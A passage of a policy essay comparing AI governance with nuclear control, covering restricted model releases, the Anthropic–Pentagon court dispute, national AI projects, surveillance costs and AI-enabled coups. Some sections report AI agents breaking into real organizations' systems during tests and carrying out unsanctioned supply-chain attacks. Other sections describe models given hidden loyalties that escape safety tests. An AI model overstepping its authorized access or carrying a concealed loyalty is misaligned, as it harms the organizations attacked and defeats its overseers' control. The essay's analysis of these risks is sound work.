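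One company's decision to restrict a model's release doesn't bind its rivals, and GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the British tests within weeks. If even one developer sells an equally capable model to everybody, the caution of the others achieves little. This supports a common rule for all developers of such models, which would still allow several developers to build them.

The other weakness is that a company has to decide who counts as a defender. A lock on a nuclear weapon can stop a legitimate commander as well as a thief, and restricting a model can likewise keep it from a hospital that needs to test its own network. Companies may favor customers who are large, familiar or profitable. Kapoor and Narayanan called Project Glasswing important but insufficient on its own, and recommended AI-assisted security testing for the schools, hospitals and small businesses that can't do it themselves.

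### When the developer's own agents get out

Restricting access to a model protects against outsiders, but it does little to stop an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on computers by itself) from doing something its owner never authorized. Several such incidents happened in 2026 at companies that owned their models, guarded the weights and controlled who could use them.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The AI Security Institute, a public body, has also reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October it described changes to its testing security.

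In September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it depends on. No real system was at risk, but the result suggests that the July attack was not simply a quirk of one test.

An AI developer has to protect a model from thieves and also stop the model itself from getting out through the communications system. The second task has no close parallel in nuclear custody, because a warhead doesn't try to escape. A developer with a monopoly on a model and excellent security against theft can still lose control of what the model does. A state-run project would face the same difficulty, because control depends on how the operators test and supervise the model, whoever owns it.

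In response, OpenAI said in August that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated testing environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and automatic monitoring that can interrupt a risky action. These measures resemble the strict internal discipline that Winner expected of the people who handle the bomb, but any competent operator could adopt them, and several could do so independently.

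Wide access would not have prevented the incidents. If a thousand organizations ran similar agents, some would set up their tests badly, and many would have fewer specialists to notice the mistake. When a single company runs the agents, it can stop all of them at once, and investigators know whom to question. This helps little if the company doesn't notice an attack in time, which is a reason for outsiders to monitor such tests too.

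## Whether states take control of AI in any case

A government may take control of AI even if nothing about the technology, including its cost or danger, requires it to. It will do so if it is afraid enough that a rival state will get ahead or that a domestic company will become too powerful to govern. This argument is mainly about the state's authority over how AI is used. Some of its supporters expect the state to run the leading project, while others think it only has to make sure that the companies obey.

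### How competition can decide the outcome

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the general mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Constructivists study particular inventions closely and find people making choices, whereas determinists look at long stretches of history and see similar technologies bringing similar institutions. Dafoe argued that both can be right, because competition between societies removes many of the differences that local choices create. He called this military-economic adaptationism. It works in four steps:

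1. Societies combine technologies and institutions in different ways.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
3. The societies that have them conquer, outgrow or intimidate the rest, many of which copy them to survive.
4. In time the successful combinations become common, even if few people would have chosen them.

Japan is a good example. Its shoguns were able to keep guns scarce and most foreigners out for more than two centuries because no rival seriously threatened the country. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years new rulers had abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription so that Japan could resist foreign powers.

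Competition leaves a state less freedom when its rival's advantage is larger. If one country's power grows 1 percent a year faster than its rival's, the ratio between them takes about 70 years to double, so a country can put up with a slightly inefficient institution for generations. At 10 percent, the ratio doubles in a little over seven years. People who expect AI to speed up research and weapons development enormously think a state could lose its independence within a few years of falling behind.

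Winner argues that the bomb itself makes central control necessary, whereas Dafoe attributes the pressure to competition between rivals, which would ease if they reached a reliable agreement. Dafoe's mechanism also does not imply that the most centralized arrangement wins. The state-run Manhattan Project succeeded, but the Soviet Union, which planned its computer industry centrally, decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines and fell far behind. China's government faces few legal obstacles to nationalization and badly wants to catch up in AI, yet it has left the development of the country's best models to companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Competition may favor several private developers under state supervision.

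### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected AI to begin automating AI research around then, which could turn a lead of months into a decisive military advantage. He thought startups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that their executives should not command anything so powerful. Once officials understood this, he expected them to act as suddenly as governments did when Covid spread in early 2020.

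Aschenbrenner thought the state could take control without buying the AI companies. It might form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers, or deal with them as it does with Lockheed Martin and other defense contractors. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site.

In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. A year later President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in the order launching it. But the mission gives scientists a shared AI platform based on the national laboratories' computers and leaves companies to develop frontier models. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast may still come true.

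*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same rivalry but rejects such a project. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States openly raced to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), China would spy on the project and disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks rather than wait to lose, and might eventually attack its data centers. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his coauthors called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They wanted states to rely on it while keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

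This kind of deterrence works only if each side notices a dangerous project in time and has some idea of what the other will tolerate. Satellites can detect a missile launch or a new data center, but a better training method may leave no outward sign. A government that doubted the deterrent would have a strong reason to put soldiers around its data centers and vet the people who work there. The strategy could lead to some of the state control that Aschenbrenner predicted, though without a single national project.

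### Whether a state can tolerate a powerful company

In March 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson applied the argument to a company's power within its own country in his Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment*. The essay begins with international law. Thompson argued that a law works only if someone can enforce it, and since nobody can enforce laws against powerful states, power decides disputes between them. The United States could therefore bomb Iran, but it can't treat North Korea the same way because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

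Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that if AI is that important, a company that builds it and decides how others may use it is creating a power that could rival the military. In his view, the United States would then either make the company accept a subordinate position, or else destroy it or remove its leader. Thompson acknowledged that models were not yet that powerful. He also objected that Amodei, unlike the president and Congress, was not elected.

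The economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agreed with Thompson in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay on his blog Noahpinion. He argued that a state has to keep a monopoly on force, since it can't make laws or protect anyone if a private army can defeat it. This is why an American may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb. Dividing superintelligence among several companies would not solve the problem, he argued, because there would then be several private powers stronger than the state instead of one. In Smith's view, AI companies can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

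Both arguments support state authority over the most dangerous uses of AI, but neither shows that the state must own the models. Private companies build warplanes, missiles and nuclear submarines, and the state keeps its monopoly on force by deciding who may buy these weapons and when anyone may fire them. Thompson didn't want AI limited to a few owners. He argued that open-source models are safer in the end because the best defense against AI will be more AI.

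That position is hard to reconcile with another of Smith's worries. He imagined a teenager using an AI agent to order a deadly virus, and asked why governments control tanks but not agents that may soon be more dangerous. Part of his answer was that agents, like cars, are too useful to withhold from the public. Even a government that could make every company obey could not recall a model that people have already downloaded.

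### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Thompson and Smith were writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the department's use of Claude always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down the copies on the department's systems.

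In the fall of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei replied publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), noting that Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. In passages that Stratechery reprinted, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but said current models were too unreliable for them.

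According to the order, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic on February 24, 2026, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

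More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI said the same evening that it had reached its own agreement with the department.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, choosing it over the Defense Production Act. The next day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, covering the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, not everything a military contractor did with it.

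### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and it could cite only a lack of trust in the company. Lin's permanent injunction blocked the government-wide order and the ban on doing business with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

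Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the government's side. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but he thought the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

The other case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case (*Order*, 2026). In reasoning quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

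According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't reach the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had looked at a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

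The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a response to failed contract negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and on November 18 the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. In the meantime, the second designation and Lin's injunction against the broader measures both remain in force.

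### Leverage without ownership

The government put severe pressure on Anthropic without owning any of it. Its power came mainly from being a customer of the companies Anthropic depends on. Thompson noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google host Anthropic's models and all have contracts with the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, could have ruined Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

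Even so, the government did not get the contract it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The next day, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war. So far, neither of Thompson's two options has happened, although his prediction was about AI powerful enough to rival an army.

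Having the technology mattered less in this dispute than it would have with a bomb. The department already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. But it had no legal right to use them as it liked and no way to obtain better models in future, and Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training. A government that wants lasting authority over AI needs the cooperation of the people who make the next model, and that is harder to take by force than a copy of an existing one.

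The dispute is also weak evidence that states must control AI companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If so, the department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, which Lin said it was entitled to do. The government also kept working with Anthropic where it needed the company. In April, senior White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos, the model with unusual cyber skills, while the government argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic.

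National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's ruling may let the government use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, even if they mean no harm. A future administration could use the threat of exclusion to influence what uses many companies allow. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the United States would increase its control over AI developers by combining such measures, without taking ownership. That approach leaves the companies to pay for their own data centers.

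### A weapon or an industry

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He thought the Pentagon had good reason not to buy from a supplier that might cut it off, and said he would probably have refused the deal himself. But he objected to the attempt to destroy a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

Patel objected to the nuclear comparison because a bomb does one thing, whereas AI has thousands of uses. He compared AI to industrialization instead. Factories made chemical weapons and bombers possible, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and did not give the state control of all industry. He also objected that several companies can build frontier models, so a state has little reason to take over one of them if it can sign a contract with another.

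Patel's friend Aschenbrenner had called it "an insane proposition" to let a startup develop superintelligence. Patel agreed that private companies are poorly suited to the task, but he thought nobody was qualified, and he saw no reason to believe the White House or the Pentagon would do better. He feared that officials could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to cover a model that criticized their policies.

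His history understates how much the state controlled private industry in wartime. The American government took over the railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920, and in 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make weapons. But both measures ended after the wars, with the railways returned to their owners, and the state's power was limited even in wartime. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Industrialization is therefore a precedent for temporary state control in an emergency.

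Patel's argument about competition depends on several companies staying near the frontier. He conceded that if only one organization could build superhuman hackers and robot armies, and might use them to take over the world, that organization should not be a private company. About ten developers have strong general-purpose models today, and the best open-weight models are several months behind the closed ones. Both facts support his argument for now. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader pulled far ahead, he and Thompson would mostly agree.

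Thompson said in a follow-up a day later that he was analyzing what states do, not endorsing it. According to the notes in Ray Data Co's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), he contrasted the bomb, which the government paid for from the start, with AI, which private companies developed for civilian markets. In his account, the government is just another customer for AI, but it will use force if it cannot buy enough control over a sufficiently powerful technology.

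In an interview summarized by TBPN Digest (2026), Thompson argued that AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, which a developer can raise only by selling to everyone. He compared this with Robert Noyce, a founder of the chip company Intel, who sold chips to the government but refused to design them exclusively for it. Only commercial customers could pay for the continual investment that made the chips better.

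Thompson's point is strong against a government that wants to replace the whole industry, because the industry's four largest American investors plan capital spending for 2026 that is not far below the entire defense budget. The point is weaker against a project that needs only one large data center and a few hundred researchers, since a frontier training run may cost several billion dollars, which the Pentagon could afford. But the project would also have to pay for failed experiments and each new generation of models, without the income that now supports them. A government therefore has a reason to leave the companies in private hands even if it wants the final say over what they build.

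### One project, or several

Supporters of a single national project expect three main benefits. One organization with government help would be easier to protect from spies than several companies. It could pause to solve a safety problem without fear of a domestic competitor overtaking it. It could also pool the developers' computers. If five equal developers combined their hardware, they could do a training run five times as large as any of them could alone. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so the merger would put them roughly a year ahead of their separate plans. That gain would come only once, and the project would lose it if progress slowed without competition.

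In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considered how a single project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but could intensify the race with China, because China would see a rival government behind the project. Its effect on security was uncertain, since it might have better defenses but would also attract more determined spies. Forethought was more confident that one project would concentrate power. Rival developers can expose one another's mistakes and give customers and governments alternatives, and a merger would remove those checks. Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would be worse than several.

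Much of the disagreement is about whether supervision can provide the same benefits as a merger. A government can help several companies guard their weights and can require all of them to run the same safety tests. Making them all slow down together would be harder, especially if China did not slow down. The case for a merger is therefore strongest when a short pause is essential and the companies can't agree on one.

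*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a national race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. The same assumption implies that whoever controls the winning project could escape democratic control at home. And if people might lose control of such a system, building it first would not protect the winner. The argument applies only to AI that powerful, so a state that cares about ordinary military and economic uses could still gain from a lead.

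An international project might avoid the race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would share its benefits and enforce a ban on developing such AI elsewhere, but others could still build narrower systems. MAGIC would face the same obstacle as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, since the countries that are ahead would have to give up their lead before they could be sure the ban worked. The proposal did not address whether a ban was politically feasible.

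Forethought has suggested Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a more realistic model. The United States started it in 1964 with a group of mostly Western countries and at first held a majority of the votes. Its partners accepted this in return for access to the satellites and a share in the organization, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined. An AI project could likewise begin without universal agreement. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did no great harm, but if AI development split the same way and two blocs raced to build superintelligence, the main problem would remain unsolved.

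### AI law beside nuclear law

No major government has put AI under anything like the American nuclear monopoly of 1946. The nearest American precedent is a modest one from 2023, when an order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, his administration also withdrew export rules that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries.

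On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld its designation as a supply chain risk. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Some U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

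The European Union has the most detailed rules for developers. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the uses that matter most to Thompson's argument.

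China has tighter control over what AI companies offer the public. A chatbot provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before a public launch, and must keep the model's answers within the state's censorship rules. Companies also have a general legal duty to assist the intelligence services. But the 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover organizations that develop models without offering them to the public, and Chinese developers may publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which no government would allow with a nuclear bomb design.

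There is no international inspection of AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table compares the main parts of the nuclear regime with AI law and practice in late 2026.

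| | Nuclear weapons and material | AI in the United States | AI in the European Union | AI in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | States own the weapons; some allow private ownership of reactor fuel | Companies own the chips and weights | Companies own most of them; public money supports shared computing centers | Mostly companies; the state has small stakes in some |
| Secrecy by law | American law treats weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it | No equivalent for private research | No equivalent; developers of the largest models must protect them from theft | General secrecy laws; many developers publish their weights |
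| Licensing | Private operators need a license for reactors and enrichment plants | No federal license to train or release a model; some states require safety plans | No license; developers must notify the Commission about the largest models | Public chatbots need a security assessment and registration |
| State authority over use | Only the state may possess or use the weapons | Purchasing rules, emergency powers and a voluntary accord | Bans on some uses; the Commission can require a model's withdrawal; military uses are exempt | Censorship rules and a duty to assist the intelligence services |
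| International inspection | Inspectors check civilian material in most countries, but not the nuclear states' weapons | None; an incident channel with China | None; the Commission can examine models sold in the EU | None; an incident channel with the United States |

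## What AI does to the distribution of power in society

A government that leaves AI development to private companies can still buy their models and use them to watch its citizens. In Winner's terms, this concerns external conditions, meaning the order of the society around a technology. Using AI could make a centralized state stronger and cheaper to run, even if building AI doesn't require one.

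In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. "Power to" is the ability to get things done, and "power over" is the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. A language model that explains a lease gives a tenant more power to contest an eviction, while a program that scores tenants gives landlords more power over them. Lazar thinks AI increases both kinds, and that people who are already privileged usually get more of the "power to".

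### The price of watching everyone

The number of people a state can employ has usually limited how closely it can watch its population. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had many informants and about 91,000 full-time staff, or one staff member for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million officers, who would cost $190 billion a year at $100,000 each. Lazar notes that automated surveillance needs far less labor.

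Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who compared AI to industrialization, estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every surveillance camera in America. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and an open-weight model that reads a million tokens for 10 cents. For n cameras, s seconds between frames, k tokens per frame and a price of p dollars per token, the yearly cost is

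n × (31,536,000 / s) × k × p,

where 31,536,000 is the number of seconds in a year. One camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 to process. For 100 million cameras the total is $31.5 billion, which Patel rounded to $30 billion. That is about $90 per American, compared with the $140 per person that Bostrom estimated for monitoring the whole world.

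The formula multiplies its terms, so the cost changes in proportion to each one. Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the last, which adds the expense of the text the model writes about what it sees, which Patel left out.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| One frame every minute | $5.3 billion |
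| 250 tokens per frame | $7.9 billion |
| A better model at $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
| 10 million cameras | $3.2 billion |
| A 50-token note on every frame, at $0.40 per million tokens | $37.8 billion |

A government that settled for one frame a minute from 10 million cameras would pay only about $530 million.

Patel also assumed that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would bring his figure down to about $300 million after two years. This is roughly in line with Demirer and colleagues' finding that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 fell a thousandfold. If prices fell only threefold a year, reaching $300 million would take a little over four years, but a rich state could afford the system either way.

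It would also need about 500,000 H100 chips, if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. The cameras would produce 10 billion tokens per second, and a model with 10 billion weights performs about two operations per weight for each token, so it would need 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. In eight-chip servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, the chips would use 625 megawatts before cooling, about two-thirds of the capacity of the largest AI data center. Few organizations other than a large government could build that.

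Such a system might not work, despite its low cost. Many cameras belong to shops and households, and somebody would have to connect them and obtain the footage. Mistakes would also be a serious problem. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a million, it would raise 315 million false alarms a year, or more than 860,000 a day. Officers would have to check them, which would bring back much of the labor that AI had saved, unless the state let other AI systems do the checking or was willing to punish innocent people.

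Even if a government could afford mass surveillance, the law might not allow it. Patel overstated the legal risk when he wrote that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history. But he had reason to worry about how officials interpret the law. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some of them might prove useful later.

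Patel concluded that only laws and political norms could stop a government from using AI for mass surveillance. He did not expect AI companies to prevent it by refusing to take part, because once an open-weight model can describe a camera feed well enough, a government can run it without any company's consent. Having more developers would not help, for the same reason. Restricting access to the best models would therefore protect people from surveillance for a year or two at most.

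### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Nobody has built the system in Patel's estimate, but Chinese police have bought facial recognition on a large scale. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the technology helps the government keep control. They gathered news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They searched these for contracts with 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

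The researchers followed each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), local security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were probably reacting to it.

Some other change, such as a local economic slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues counted only the unrest that weather helped to predict. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has no obvious connection with police budgets. Measured this way, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

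Comparing prefectures directly would not reveal the effect of police AI on later unrest, because places with more unrest also bought more of it. The study instead tested whether weather that usually favors unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI, and found that it did. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger stock of both AI and high-resolution cameras weakened it by about half. Cameras alone made no noticeable difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

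The technology also replaced some police work. Departments that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Firms whose first security contract followed unrest had produced about 49 percent more software within two years of the contract, including products for private customers. Beraja and colleagues call this a mutually reinforcing relationship, in which a government seeking control pays for better AI, which then strengthens its control.

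The evidence that unrest leads to AI purchases is stronger than the evidence that the purchases suppress unrest. In two of the four versions of the main test, the suppression effect narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The weather is random, but prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so some unmeasured difference between them could still affect the result. News reports may also miss events that the authorities censored, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

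China was an authoritarian state long before it had facial recognition, so the study is evidence that AI can help such a government, not that it creates one. A ruling party can also become more powerful without owning the technology, even when many companies make it. Local governments made the purchases in the main tests, and 1,095 firms in the data won at least one public security contract.

### Rulers who need fewer people

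Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Patel gives two other examples. Border guards in Berlin did not shoot at the crowds in November 1989, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as a real attack.

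Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to join it. They describe three ways this could happen:

- a head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally;
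- someone at an AI developer gives a model a secret loyalty, which safety tests miss and which the model keeps when the army or government starts using it;
- a few people keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons better than any opponent can.

A coup is generally easier to carry out when it needs fewer people, so it matters whether AI can replace some of them. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all go along is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. This calculation is simplified, because a coup can survive some refusals and people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch what others do and may all obey or all refuse.

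To prevent such coups, Davidson and his coauthors want developers to build models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developers' own executives. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties. Developers would share their most capable systems with several institutions, so that no small group had sole access to them, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

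One objection is that the full danger depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Today's models can write software and plans, but an army still needs people to drive vehicles, repair equipment and guard bases. That may leave time to set up safeguards, though a government could automate its communications and intelligence work long before it had robot soldiers.

Another risk is that a leader who wants more power could appoint the auditors, or accuse his opponents of plotting a coup and put his own people in charge of the AI companies. Sharing the best models more widely could also put them in reach of people who would misuse them. Davidson's plan would therefore have to give access to institutions that can check one another, such as legislatures and courts, but not to everybody.

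In discussing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Patel said he thought AI should have a firm sense of right and wrong, since human conscience has prevented disasters. But he acknowledged that people disagree about which orders a moral AI should refuse. An army can't rely on a model built to refuse illegal orders if it might also refuse lawful ones. If several developers write different rules for their models, no single company or ministry decides which orders AI will refuse across the whole government.

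A small group could use AI to stage a coup, which is a reason not to give one organization control of the best models. Winner thought the bomb had to be under one chain of command to be safe. But if Davidson and his coauthors are right, a democracy is safer when no single chain of command controls all its most capable AI.

### Plutonium, chips and private conversations

A state can also become more intrusive by trying to keep a dangerous technology from criminals. Winner took an example of this from *Policing Plutonium*, a 1975 law review article by Russell Ayres. At the time, the nuclear industry hoped to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and burn it in other reactors. But if plutonium became an ordinary fuel, thieves would have many more chances to steal it.

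As Winner explains the argument, guarding plutonium could lead to background checks, wiretaps and informers, both for workers in the industry and for people outside it. Ayres expected growing stocks of plutonium to create pressure to weaken the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. If someone stole enough plutonium, he thought there would be an overwhelming case for "literally turning the country upside down" to get it back.

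The United States never tested this forecast. President Carter suspended commercial plutonium recycling in 1977, and the industry did not take it up on a large scale after President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. France, however, has used recycled plutonium in power reactors since 1987 and moves it by road under armed guard. It still has free elections and independent courts. Nobody is known to have stolen enough French plutonium for a bomb, so the French case is evidence against Ayres's fears about routine security, but not against his fears about what a government would do after a theft.

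A register of large AI data centers would intrude much less than Ayres feared. Companies own most of these centers, and the state would learn little about anyone's private life from knowing where they keep thousands of chips. Extending the register to gaming cards in people's homes would be more intrusive, because the state would have to track millions of individuals.

Monitoring what people ask an AI model is like reading their letters, and guarding plutonium never required such an intrusion on people outside the nuclear industry. Companies that run closed models already look for signs of misuse, and their users discuss illnesses, debts and politics with the models. A law that made companies report suspicious conversations could help officials catch someone planning an attack, but it would also let them see what innocent people are worried about, and the definition of "suspicious" could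 grow to include criticism of the government.

Models that people run at home would be even harder to monitor. If a model were stolen, the police could never be sure they had found every copy, so a government might decide that searching is pointless or never feel able to stop. No government searched its whole country for copies when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, but that model was too weak to cause alarm.

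If the few companies that have a dangerous model guard it well, they could spare everyone else from surveillance. Strict control inside an organization can be an alternative to strict control of society, although it can also spread to society, as Winner feared. This protection lasts only until others publish models with the same abilities.

### What individuals gain

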